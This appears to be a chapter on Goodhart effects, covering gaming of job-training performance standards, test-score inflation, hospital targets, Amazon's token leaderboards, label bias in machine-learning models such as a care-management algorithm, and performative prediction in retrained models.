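Many organisations reward a proxy only when it reaches a threshold. If a help desk earns a bonus at 90%, it gains nothing by going from 80% to 85% or from 91% to 95%, so its staff have the strongest reason to raise the figure when it is just below 90%. Some of the best evidence on thresholds comes from the US Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), a 1982 federal law under which local agencies typically received extra money if they met performance standards. In the early years, the most important standard was the share of trainees who had jobs when the agency formally graduated them.

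Agencies could report a trainee's employment status on the day training ended or at any time in the next 90 days. An agency scored best by immediately graduating trainees who had jobs and keeping the others on its books until they found work or the 90 days ran out. The economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke, in a chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011), report that this timing raised the measured employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%. About a quarter of the trainees with jobs at graduation no longer had the same job three months later, so an agency could lose credit by waiting to graduate a trainee who already had a job.

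The end of the financial year created a further choice. Imagine an agency that needs a 60% employment rate to win its award. It has graduated 100 people this year, and has another 20 who finished training recently but are still unemployed. It can graduate them now or carry them over into next year's figures. Its best choice depends on how it has done so far:

| Employed graduates so far, out of 100 | Unemployed trainees to graduate now, out of 20 | Final employment rate | Trainees carried into next year |
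|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 20 | 62.5% | 0 |
| 66 | 10 | 60.0% | 10 |
| 55 | 20 | 45.8% | 0 |

Courty and Marschke found in the records that agencies doing very well or very badly against the standard were quicker to graduate unemployed trainees who finished late in the year. An agency at 75 can graduate everyone and still meet the standard. An agency at 66 graduates as many as it can without missing the standard. An agency at 55 has already lost this year's award, so it graduates everyone to avoid carrying unemployed trainees into the next year. This pattern is hard to explain by the trainees' needs, so it is unusually clear evidence of gaming.

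Manipulating timing need not harm anyone, since officials who know that agencies inflate the employment rate by about 11 points can discount it. Courty and Marschke therefore looked for signs that it also affected training. Agencies were more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the programme year, and people who trained in June had smaller earnings gains. Gains were also smaller at agencies that manipulated timing more. This comparison between agencies is weaker evidence than the June results, because a badly run agency might both train people poorly and rely more on tricks to meet the standard. The June results link the smaller gains to the deadline itself.

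According to research the chapter reviews, thresholds produce similar behaviour elsewhere. Company sales vary more at the end of the financial year, when firms calculate salespeople's bonuses, than in the middle. Undergraduates' marks cluster just above the grade boundaries. In both cases, some of the effect may come from people doing real work at a different time, which is less wasteful than falsifying records but still unlikely to be the best use of their effort.

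When targets depend on past results, good results raise the next target, which gives people a reason to hold back. This is known as the ratchet effect. Suppose a support agent gains $5 for every ticket resolved above target and loses $5 for every ticket below it, and the manager sets each quarter's target at the previous quarter's total. Resolving one more ticket this quarter earns the agent $5 now but costs $5 next quarter, so the incentive almost disappears. An agent who permanently resolves 20 more tickets a quarter earns an extra $100 once, then has to keep up the faster pace for no extra pay.

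Heckman and colleagues describe this incentive in the job-training programme, where politicians wanted to show continuous improvement. Agencies could make later improvement easier by showing poor results early. This strategy assumes, however, that people understand how their pay works. *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (2023) reports field and laboratory experiments in which workers missed some of the incentives in complicated pay schemes and put in more effort than fully rational workers would have, which improved efficiency. A complicated ratchet may therefore discourage effort less than a simple one, at least until staff understand it.

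### Testing whether a rewarded measure still works

The job-training agencies could also raise their employment rates by choosing applicants who would probably have found jobs anyway, a practice known as cream skimming. The most employable applicants might also benefit most from the training, so choosing them isn't necessarily a mistake. To show that it does harm, researchers have to estimate value added, the difference between what trainees earn and what they would have earned without training. Such estimates are rare, but JTPA had a randomised evaluation, which offered training to randomly selected applicants.

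James Heckman and Jeffrey Smith, in their chapter of the same volume, conclude that cream skimming was an important feature of the programme. They also found that eligibility rules, lack of information and people's own choices helped explain who took part. Comparing trainees only with the local population would therefore overstate the effect of the performance standards.

In *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, Courty and Marschke (2008) compare the association between a measure and value added before and after officials start rewarding the measure. Before the reward, training agencies have no reason to favour actions that raise the measure over other useful actions. Afterwards they do, and if some of those actions add little value, the association should weaken. Researchers can therefore test for distortion without knowing how the agencies raised their scores.

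They applied the test to a change in the JTPA measures around 1990, when officials began to reward employment and earnings three months after graduation instead of at graduation. The results gave some support to the prediction that the association would weaken. This is more direct evidence of a Goodhart effect than a list of tricks, because it concerns the link between proxy and outcome. But like Strathern's version of the law, the result is about the measure, which can get worse without the outcome getting worse, so it doesn't show that training deteriorated.

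Marschke's separate study of the same reforms suggests that officials can also misjudge which measures are distorted. Measuring outcomes later appeared to encourage more intensive training, which raised long-term earnings. At the same time, officials stopped rewarding agencies for keeping down the cost per trainee, because they thought this discouraged long courses. It did, but the longest and most expensive option, classroom vocational training, produced the smallest earnings gains of the main types. The cost measure looked like the cruder proxy, but it had usefully discouraged this training. Agencies offered more of it once the measure had gone, which offset the benefits of later measurement.

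Local managers learn from daily experience how to influence a measure, while its designers work far from the agencies. Courty and Marschke conclude that designers can't anticipate every response. The Workforce Investment Act, which replaced JTPA, measured outcomes after six months, leaving managers less room to choose graduation dates strategically. It also introduced a comparison of earnings before and after training. But people often enter training just after their earnings have dipped, so their earnings would tend to recover even if the training were useless.

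### When people mistake the measure for the goal

In the models so far, people know the difference between the measure and the outcome, and pursue the measure because it pays. Surrogation is the tendency to forget that difference. A manager who wants satisfied customers and sees a satisfaction score every week may begin to think of the score as satisfaction.

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, tested whether pay strengthens this tendency. In two experiments, they compared managers paid on a single measure of a strategic goal with managers paid on several measures of the same goal. The results supported their prediction that people paid on one measure would be more likely to treat it as the goal. The proposed explanation is attribute substitution, in which people unconsciously answer an easier question in place of a difficult one. For example, a manager trying to judge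 whether customers are satisfied might rely on last week's score. With several scores, people are more likely to notice that none of them is the goal.

The researchers also had to rule out self-interest, since someone who wants a bonus will favour the measure even if they aren't confused. The tendency persisted when the researchers removed the incentive, and when they changed the pay so that people lost money by maximising the measure. Paul Black and colleagues later found surrogation in an experiment where people only saw a measure and their pay didn't depend on it. This supports Ridgway's view of measures kept purely for information.

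Surrogation makes a distorted measure harder to correct. A manager who knowingly chases a bonus will stop when the bonus ends, but one who has come to believe in the measure may continue. Jeremiah Bentley's experiments suggest that chasing a bonus can lead people to believe in the measure. People who distorted their decisions to earn a bonus then changed their beliefs about how much the measure contributed to the outcome, possibly to avoid admitting to themselves that they were doing something pointless. Letting them explain their decisions in writing reduced both the distortion and the change in belief.

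Surrogation is harder to identify outside the laboratory. Michael Harris and William Tayler, in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, use the example of Wells Fargo, an American bank whose strategy was to build long-term relationships with customers. The bank tracked cross-selling (the sale of additional products to existing customers), and staff opened accounts that customers hadn't requested. Harris and Tayler argue that the bank had replaced its strategy with the metric. But staff were also under pressure to meet sales targets, so they might have opened the accounts even if they understood that this didn't build relationships with customers.

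Harris and Tayler recommend paying people on several measures, as the 2012 experiments would suggest. This may help people remember the goal, but as Ridgway objected, they still have to guess how much of one measure to trade for another.

### Test scores in schools

In the 1990s, Kentucky rewarded or penalised schools according to their results on the state's own tests, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). Scores rose sharply. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined how much of the rise reflected real learning. If students had learned more mathematics, their scores should also have risen on other mathematics tests, including tests with no consequences for their schools.

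The main comparison was with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of students across the country. Kentucky had based KIRIS partly on the NAEP frameworks, so the two tests should have had a good deal in common. They gave very different results:

| Subject and group | Comparison test | Gain on the comparison test |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, fourth grade, 1992–94 | NAEP | No sign of the large KIRIS gain |
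| Mathematics, fourth and eighth grades, 1992–94 | NAEP | About a quarter of the KIRIS gain |
| Mathematics and reading, high school | ACT college-admissions test | No sign of the large KIRIS gain |
| Science, high school | ACT college-admissions test | About a fifth of the KIRIS gain |

Even the quarter of the mathematics gain that appeared on NAEP may have had little to do with the rewards, because other states made similar progress. Kentucky teachers and principals surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) credited their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

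Scores can rise more on one test than on another without being inflated. If a state test covers fractions in detail and a national test covers them briefly, a school that teaches fractions better will improve more on the state test, and the improvement will be real. For this reason, Koretz and Hamilton (2003) warn in *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains* that the comparison is useful only when the gap is very large. A fourfold difference in mathematics and no matching gains in reading are probably large enough, especially as KIRIS drew on the NAEP frameworks. The ACT results are less persuasive because students took the ACT to apply to college and were not a cross-section of their schools.

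Kentucky's fourth-grade NAEP reading scores did rise later, between 1994 and 1998, but the state excluded some students with disabilities from the 1998 assessment, which could have raised the average. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that a researcher compared the excluded students with similar students who had taken the state's own reading test, and concluded that the NAEP gain was as large as first reported. This doesn't contradict the earlier study, which covered different years, and Kentucky's reforms may have taken time to improve reading. However, the correction relied on the state test, and NAEP was valuable because it was independent of that test.

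Research in Chicago found a similar mix of effort and distortion. Mathematics and reading scores rose sharply after the city introduced an accountability policy in 1996–97, according to a study by Brian Jacob that Heckman and colleagues summarise. Schools also placed more students in special education, held more students back before they reached the critical tests, and moved effort away from science and social studies, which had lower stakes. The multitask model predicts this shift in effort when tasks compete for the same hours.

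### Hospitals and waiting times

Research on English health targets has reached conflicting conclusions. In the early 2000s the government set maximum waiting times for patients and held hospital managers responsible for meeting them. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the gaming that followed, and Heckman and colleagues cite their work for the phrase "hitting the target and missing the point". Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which didn't adopt the same targets and penalties, and found that the English targets reduced waiting times. Steven Kelman and John Friedman studied the target for emergency departments and found a substantial improvement, with little evidence of the distortions critics predicted.

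These findings can all be true. Some hospitals may have manipulated their records while others treated patients faster, and an average can improve despite a good deal of cheating. The targets also measured something patients care about directly, because a shorter wait is part of good care. A job on the 90th day after training is only a sign that the training may have worked, so in the model above, the angle between proxy and outcome was probably smaller for waiting times than for job placement. But the favourable studies depend on records from the same hospitals whose managers were under pressure, so evidence about patients' health is more convincing than evidence about recorded waits alone.

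American report cards, which publish information about how hospitals perform, worked less well. A 2003 study by David Dranove and colleagues found that providers responded by treating patients who were less severely ill, and concluded that the report cards had made patients worse off overall. A hospital can shorten its queue by working faster, but if avoiding very sick patients is an easier way to improve its published results, the measure encourages it to refuse the people who most need treatment. A pilot of team bonuses at Jobcentre Plus, Britain's public employment service, had a milder result. The bonuses increased job placements but had little effect on the quality of the service, which was measured less precisely.

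### Token leaderboards in 2026

The same problem has recently arisen at technology companies that track their employees' use of AI. Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week, and early in 2026 it began to track token consumption on internal leaderboards. Tokens are the small units of text that a language model reads and writes, so token counts measure how much a person uses AI tools but not whether the work is useful.

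Some Amazon employees responded to internal AI leaderboards by "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible. They automated unnecessary tasks with MeshClaw, an internal tool for creating AI agents, according to The Decoder's *“Tokenmaxxing” spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which relays a Financial Times report. Employees at Meta reportedly did something similar.

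Amazon said that token use would not count in performance evaluations, and its policy told managers not to consider it. The employees who spoke to the Financial Times doubted that this was true in practice. One said that managers were looking at the figures and that tracking them created "perverse incentives". Maruccia reports in *Amazon employees are inflating AI usage to top leaderboards and impress managers* that Amazon later restricted access to the team-wide statistics it had originally shared.

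Employees may still have an incentive to raise a measure after official policy removes it from the pay formula. They may compete for a place in a ranking, or suspect that a manager who has seen their figures will remember them at promotion time. Token counts are unusually easy to inflate, because an agent can consume tokens while its owner does something else. This resembles the case above in which gaming took a tenth as much effort as useful work. There, even the best bonus achieved very little, and a weak incentive was enough to produce mostly gaming.

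The evidence about Amazon is thin, though. Maruccia attributes the claims to three employees, and neither article estimates how much of the company's AI use was unnecessary. Maruccia's article opens with an editor's comment that Amazon was encouraging staff to inflate the figures, which goes further than what the employees said. They described pressure to use the tools, and managers could have applied that pressure sincerely believing that more use would mean better work.

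On 27 October 2026, Amazon published updated engineering guidelines on how developers and managers should judge the effect of AI. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* reports that in the guidelines Amazon tells engineers that consuming more tokens isn't the same as delivering more value, while maintaining that AI will be "at the center of software engineering practice".

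## What does a model learn when its training label is a proxy?

Staff who earn a bonus on a proxy usually know what their employer wants, and some will pursue it even if it costs them money. A model's only information about the goal is its training label. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, adapt the title of Kerr's paper on rewards to describe this problem. They argue that training on a mismeasured proxy can reproduce racial bias on a larger scale, and that this source of bias is harder to detect than others.

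### How the label's error enters the prediction

Let Y* be the outcome, Y the label and X the inputs the model receives. With the penalty described earlier, the average penalty for a group of identical-looking cases is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of those cases with a label of 1. Given enough data and a flexible enough formula, the model therefore approaches E[Y | X], the average label among cases with the same inputs. This average has two parts:

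E[Y | X] = E[Y* | X] + E[Y − Y* | X]

A model trained on a proxy label learns to predict what the organisation wants to know plus the label's average error for each kind of case. It learns that error as if it were signal. When the error differs systematically between kinds of case, the result is label bias.

Suppose the help desk's agents answer a common fault with one of two standard replies. Reply A links to a long manual. It solves 60% of problems, but many other customers give up, so 90% of tickets are marked resolved. Reply B offers a call with an engineer. It solves 75% of problems, and 80% of tickets are marked resolved. A model trained on the "resolved" column learns 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B, so it recommends A even though B solves more problems.

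More data doesn't help. With 100 tickets for each reply, the standard errors are three to four points, so the model has a small chance of ranking B first by luck. With a million for each, they are below 0.05 points, and the model will almost always recommend A.

If random errors in the label have the same average for every kind of case, they shift all predictions equally and leave their ranking unchanged. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* distinguishes this kind of noise, which developers can overcome with more data, from systematic errors such as the overdiagnosis of one group of patients.

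Engineers usually test a model on held-out data, meaning past cases they kept out of training. At the help desk, the held-out tickets carry the same "resolved" label as the training tickets. On equal numbers of held-out tickets for A and B, an ideal model that predicts the true rates, 0.6 for A and 0.75 for B, would have an average squared error of 0.171 against the label. The model that learned the label has a lower error, 0.125, so it does better on the test even though it recommends the worse reply.

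### The care-management algorithm

The best-known case of label bias comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes that give patients with complex conditions extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so organisations use commercial algorithms to choose patients, assuming the sickest will benefit most. By industry estimates, these algorithms cover roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

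The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the next. The researchers obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

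To measure illness independently of cost, the researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions and used laboratory results and vital signs, such as blood pressure and a blood-sugar measure of diabetes severity. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

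The algorithm predicted cost accurately but understated how ill Black patients were, because they cost less than white patients who were equally ill. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059, so the algorithm looked fair when judged on cost, its training label. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, childcare and distrust of the health system.

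The researchers then simulated a programme without this disparity. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase shows the size of the disparity, but a new label wouldn't necessarily have the same effect. The simulation used patients' recorded illnesses, which no algorithm could know in advance, and didn't add sicker white patients from below the threshold.

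To see what changing the label would do, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on different labels. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores:

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
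| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models performed reasonably by the usual measures, yet the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Doctors' judgement corrected little of the difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, while 18.3% would have been if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

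The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients of its own and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the inputs and training process unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the original label caused most of the disparity, although the test may overstate the improvement because the new label included health and was judged on a measure of health.

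### Is the label a valid measure?

The manufacturer had reasons to choose cost as the label, so the label could go wrong without anyone being careless. The programmes aimed partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that developers could anticipate such problems by using methods from the social sciences. Social scientists call something they can't observe directly, such as a patient's need for care, a construct. They ask whether a measurement is reliable, meaning that repeating it gives similar results, and whether it is valid, meaning that it captures the construct. A New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model of teacher effectiveness, which suggests that the model wasn't reliable. Insurers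 record medical costs precisely, but costs are less valid as a measure of need because they reflect a patient's access to care as well as the patient's health.

Several of Jacobs and Wallach's tests of validity apply directly to the cost label:

- Content validity asks whether the measurement covers the whole construct and nothing else. Cost fails because it includes access to care.
- Convergent validity asks whether it agrees with other measures of the same construct. Agreement between two cost-based scores is no reassurance, because both could share the same error.
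- Discriminant validity asks whether it picks up some other construct. The low share of Black patients among those selected was a warning, given how much worse Black Americans' health is on average.
- Predictive validity asks whether it is related to relevant facts that the model left out. The comparison with blood pressure and blood sugar was a test of this kind.

Predictive validity is easy to confuse with accuracy on held-out data. The cost model accurately predicted later costs on held-out data, but it failed the validity test because people with the same score differed in health. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so a measure can be valid enough for one use but not for another. For example, the same costs would be a good label for an insurer setting next year's budget.

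### Work since 2019

Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) say in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* that predicting cost is still a common way to choose patients for care management. They accept the 2019 diagnosis of label bias but warn against judging an algorithm by the share of each group it selects, since groups can differ in actual risk. On this view, the 2019 study's stronger evidence is the difference in illness between patients with equal scores, rather than the rise to 46.5%.

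Labels based on diagnoses can have a similar bias. Coots and colleagues point out that a model trained on whether a doctor has ever diagnosed a patient with diabetes would underestimate the risk in groups that see doctors less often. A label that includes a blood test largely avoids this. The 2019 study also counted chronic conditions from diagnoses in medical records, so it may have missed illnesses among patients with poor access to care. If so, the true disparity was larger than the study reported.

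Developers of heart risk scores have widened the label their models predict. An early score predicted only coronary heart disease, and critics were concerned that it left out heart failure, which was more common among Black people. A later calculator added stroke but still omitted heart failure. The American Heart Association's newer PREVENT equations include it.

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) defines a proxy label as biased if, among people with the same best possible prediction of the label, the average outcome it stands in for still differs between groups. Developers who try to make a model fairer by fitting a separate one for each group can predict the biased label more accurately but introduce unfairness in the outcome. An unbiased second proxy can reveal the disparity under certain conditions, but noise in that proxy can also hide it, so finding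 no disparity doesn't show that the model is fair.

Other work aims to catch bad labels before training. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, recommends that those who document a dataset explain how they generated its labels and flag any proxies, such as cost used to estimate need. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests AEquity, a metric that compares how learnable different groups' data are. Among high-risk patients, the metric differed significantly between Black and white patients when the label was cost, but not when it was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, it differed significantly in every comparison, so a difference doesn't by itself show that developers have chosen the wrong label.

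### Outcomes that nobody sees

In the selective labels problem, an earlier decision determines which cases get a label, so the labels can mislead even when every one is correct. For example, a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them.

Suppose 1,000 people with irregular incomes apply for loans. The loan officer interviews them and approves the 200 who have just signed a large contract, but doesn't record the contracts. Of those 200 borrowers, 190 repay. Of the 800 the officer refused, 480 would have repaid, but the bank never observes this. The repayment rate would be 67% across all 1,000 applicants, but it is 95% in the bank's records. If salaried borrowers repay 90% of the time, a model trained on these records will rate irregular earners as the safer group. When the bank replaces the officer with the model and lends to all irregular earners, about a third will default.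 Testing on held-out data wouldn't have revealed the problem, because that data also includes only loans the officer approved.

Coots and colleagues describe a possible medical case. In the data behind one heart-failure score, Black patients were unexpectedly less likely to die in hospital. One possible explanation is that patients who had already seen a cardiologist were more likely to be admitted to cardiology, and fewer Black patients had seen one. The Black patients in the data might therefore have been unusually healthy, so the score could underestimate the risk for Black patients at hospitals that serve poorer communities.

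Missing data can also do harm without any such distortion. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) shows that uncertainty makes it harder to identify equally qualified candidates in different groups. For example, two groups might each repay 80% of the time, while a bank lends only when the predicted rate is at least 85%. In the first group, detailed records let the model separate the half who repay 95% of the time from the half who repay 65%. In the second, the records are sparse, so everyone gets a prediction of 80%. The bank lends to half the first group and nobody in the second, although its predictions are correct on average for both. It therefore gets no new repayment data from the second group.

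### When an extra input makes decisions worse

Engineers often give a model every available input, on the theory that useful inputs improve its predictions and useless ones do no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove that this can fail when the label is a proxy. An input improves predictions of the label but worsens predictions of the outcome if, among cases alike in all other inputs, it rises with one and falls with the other. (The simplest version of the proof assumes that the prediction changes in a straight line with the extra input.)

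Their main example uses arrests as a label for crime. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives where police make more arrests for the same behaviour. That person probably committed fewer offences to build up the same record. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend again, yet may be more likely to be arrested. Adding neighbourhood to the model then moves its prediction of crime in the wrong direction.

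They also tested the idea on synthetic patient data released with the 2019 study. Two models predicted future costs. One used all 150 inputs, including demographics and past costs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it selected more Black patients. Leaving out inputs can therefore partly compensate for a bad label, but the researchers removed 22 inputs together, so the test doesn't show which of them made the larger model worse.

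The rule is hard to apply because engineers can calculate how an input relates to the label, but they usually don't know how it relates to the outcome, which is why they used a proxy. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group of cases, or testing the choice of inputs under a range of plausible assumptions.

### The case for proxy labels

Proxy labels are cheap to collect, plentiful and available early. A bank can see a missed payment within months but may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays in full. Many proxies are also good enough to train on. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if the label differs from the outcome only by independent random noise, adding inputs can't worsen the best predictions of the outcome, so the usual advice to use all available information holds.

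The cost label was still much better than choosing patients at random. A random 3% of patients would have about 3% of the active chronic conditions. The top 3% by predicted cost had 10.5%, and the top 3% by predicted chronic conditions had 14.8%. The cost label therefore achieved almost two-thirds of the improvement over random selection that the chronic-conditions label did, although it distributed the benefits unequally.

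A direct measure of the outcome can also be less accurate than a proxy if there is too little data. Suppose replies from the help desk solve the problem 70% of the time. An estimate of that rate from 50 follow-up calls has a standard error of about 6.5 points. If the proxy, the resolved rate, is only three points too high, it is more accurate than the calls until the desk has made about 230 of them. If it is 20 points too high, six calls are enough to give a better estimate.

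## How does a deployed model change the data it is next trained on?

A model can inherit errors from the records on which engineers train it. Once an organisation uses the model to make decisions, those decisions help to produce the next set of records. This happens through three channels, all of which could operate at the help desk:

- The model decides which cases people observe. The desk learns how customers react to the replies the model suggested, and nothing about the ones it ranked lower.
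- The model's decisions change the outcome. A customer who gets a link to a long manual may give up, while the same customer might have solved the problem with a phone call.
- People change their behaviour or their data to get a better decision. If the model moves tickets containing the word "urgent" to the front of the queue, customers will learn to write "urgent".

### Missing cases and changed outcomes

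Because of the selective labels problem, a lending model's chance errors can become permanent. Imagine 100 occupations in which 85% of people would repay a loan. The bank has made ten loans in each, and its model approves an occupation if at least eight of the ten borrowers repaid. By chance, about 18 occupations will fall short. The bank stops lending to them, so it never collects the data that would correct the error. Retraining corrects estimates that are too high much more reliably than estimates that are too low. (A model of police patrols, discussed later, has a similar problem.)

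*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on feedback loops, notes that in extreme cases a whole population can vanish from the training data. It also describes loops in which a decision based on a prediction changes the outcome. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A hospital that predicts a patient's death may withdraw life-saving treatment. These predictions are self-fulfilling, and the resulting records seem to confirm that the model was right.

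Other predictions are self-negating. Suppose a hospital's model predicts a 40% risk of readmission for a group of patients, and nurses phone every patient whose risk is above 30%. The calls halve the risk, so only 20% of the group return. The next model is trained on that outcome and predicts a 20% risk, so the nurses stop calling and the rate goes back to 40%. The model after that predicts 40%, and the calls resume. Each model fits its training data but is wrong about the next period, because its predictions change which patients the nurses call.

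### Can a published forecast come true?

Economists discussed this problem before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone, because an authoritative forecast changes what people do. In reply, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that at least one forecast will come true even after people react to it, provided that the outcome changes continuously with the forecast (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*).

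When the outcome is a percentage, a forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low. If the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, some forecast must equal the outcome it produces. The hospital has no such forecast because its readmission rate jumps. The rate is 40% for any forecast up to 30% and 20% for any forecast above that.

Even when an accurate forecast exists, retraining may not find it. Suppose a bank sets interest rates according to its forecast of the default rate, and each year's forecast equals the previous year's actual rate. If 10% of borrowers would default anyway and each point on the forecast adds *s* points through higher interest, then

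next forecast = 10 + *s* × last forecast

With *s* = 0.5 and a first forecast of 0, the forecasts are 0, 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, approaching 20. With *s* = 1.2, they are 0, 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and so on. Under the formula, these forecasts grow without limit, although a real default rate cannot exceed 100%.

When the forecasts settle at 20%, 20% of borrowers do default, but half of those defaults happen only because the bank charged for the risk it had predicted. An auditor who compared forecasts with results would not detect this, because the forecasts are accurate.

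### Stable and optimal models

Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced a general framework for this problem in 2020 and called it performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes the distribution of what is being predicted. In ordinary machine learning, engineers assume that data come from a fixed distribution D. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the deployed model, so it becomes a function D(θ) of the model's parameters θ. Let Risk(θ, D) be the average penalty that model θ receives on data from D. In each round of retraining, engineers choose the parameters that minimise the risk on the data produced under the last model:

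θₖ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₖ))

A model is stable if retraining it on the data it produces leaves it unchanged, so that no other model does better on that data. A model is optimal if it has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)), where each candidate is evaluated on the data it would itself produce. Engineers can check stability by collecting new data, retraining and seeing whether the model changes. Optimality is harder to check because current data generally don't show what would happen under another model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

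The table uses the loan example to show how far the stable forecast can be from the forecast that has the lowest error after deployment. A default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0, and the penalty is the squared difference between that number and the forecast. A negative *s* could describe a bank that responds to a high forecast by offering debt advice, which prevents defaults.

| *s* | Stable forecast (and default rate) | Average error | Optimal forecast | Average error | Default rate under the optimal forecast |
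|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 6.7% | 0.062 | 17.5% | 0.039 | 1.25% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.16 | 0% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 0.25 | 0% or 100% | 0.10 | 10% or 90% |
| 1.2 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

With *s* = 0.5, the optimal forecast is 0%, even though 10% of borrowers then default. Its average error is lower because rarer defaults make each borrower easier to predict. But on data collected under the existing 20% forecast, the 0% forecast has an error of 0.20, compared with 0.16 for the existing one. A bank that tests new models only on past data would therefore reject the 0% forecast.

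A model can reduce its error either by fitting current data better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by moving the world towards data that are easier to predict, which they call steering. Steering helps borrowers when *s* = 0.5, but in the last row it ruins them all, even though the model is stable, optimal and free of error. With *s* = 0.8, the error is the same whether 10% or 90% of borrowers default. Prediction error is itself a proxy for what the bank and its customers want, and even the lowest possible error doesn't show whether they are getting it.

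*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where methods for finding stable models converge to the one with the highest error after deployment. The row for *s* = 0.8 illustrates this, since retraining settles at 50%, where each borrower's default is as unpredictable as a coin toss.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how the predictions influence the data, but that these predictions are often undesirable. He counts predictions as accurate if a chosen set of statistical tests can't distinguish them from real outcomes, which is a looser standard than the one from 1954. The result can therefore hold even where no single forecast would come true, as at the hospital.

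### When does retraining settle?

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining will reach a stable model under certain conditions. The theorem uses three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that one would have to move the data points to turn one into the other.
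- Smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the penalty, as a function of the parameters, can change when a data point moves by one unit.
- Strong convexity, γ, is a minimum on how sharply the penalty curves upwards around its lowest point. The sharper the curve, the less a change in the data can move the best parameters.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance from that model by at most εβ/γ. In the loan example, β and γ are equal and ε is the size of *s*, so the condition holds when *s* is between −1 and 1. With *s* = 0.5, the stable value is 20, and the distance from it halves each round, from 20 to 10 to 5.

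Retraining can go wrong if any of the three assumptions fails, because each update improves the model on the old data but also changes the data that comes next, and the change can outweigh the improvement. Retraining can still converge when the condition fails. With *s* = 1.2, for example, the forecasts settle because the default rate can't exceed 100%.

The basic framework also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data. But a borrower who defaulted because of a high interest rate will still have a bad credit record after the bank lowers its rates. Later researchers extended the theory to cases where earlier deployments still affect the data, and found conditions under which retraining still converges.

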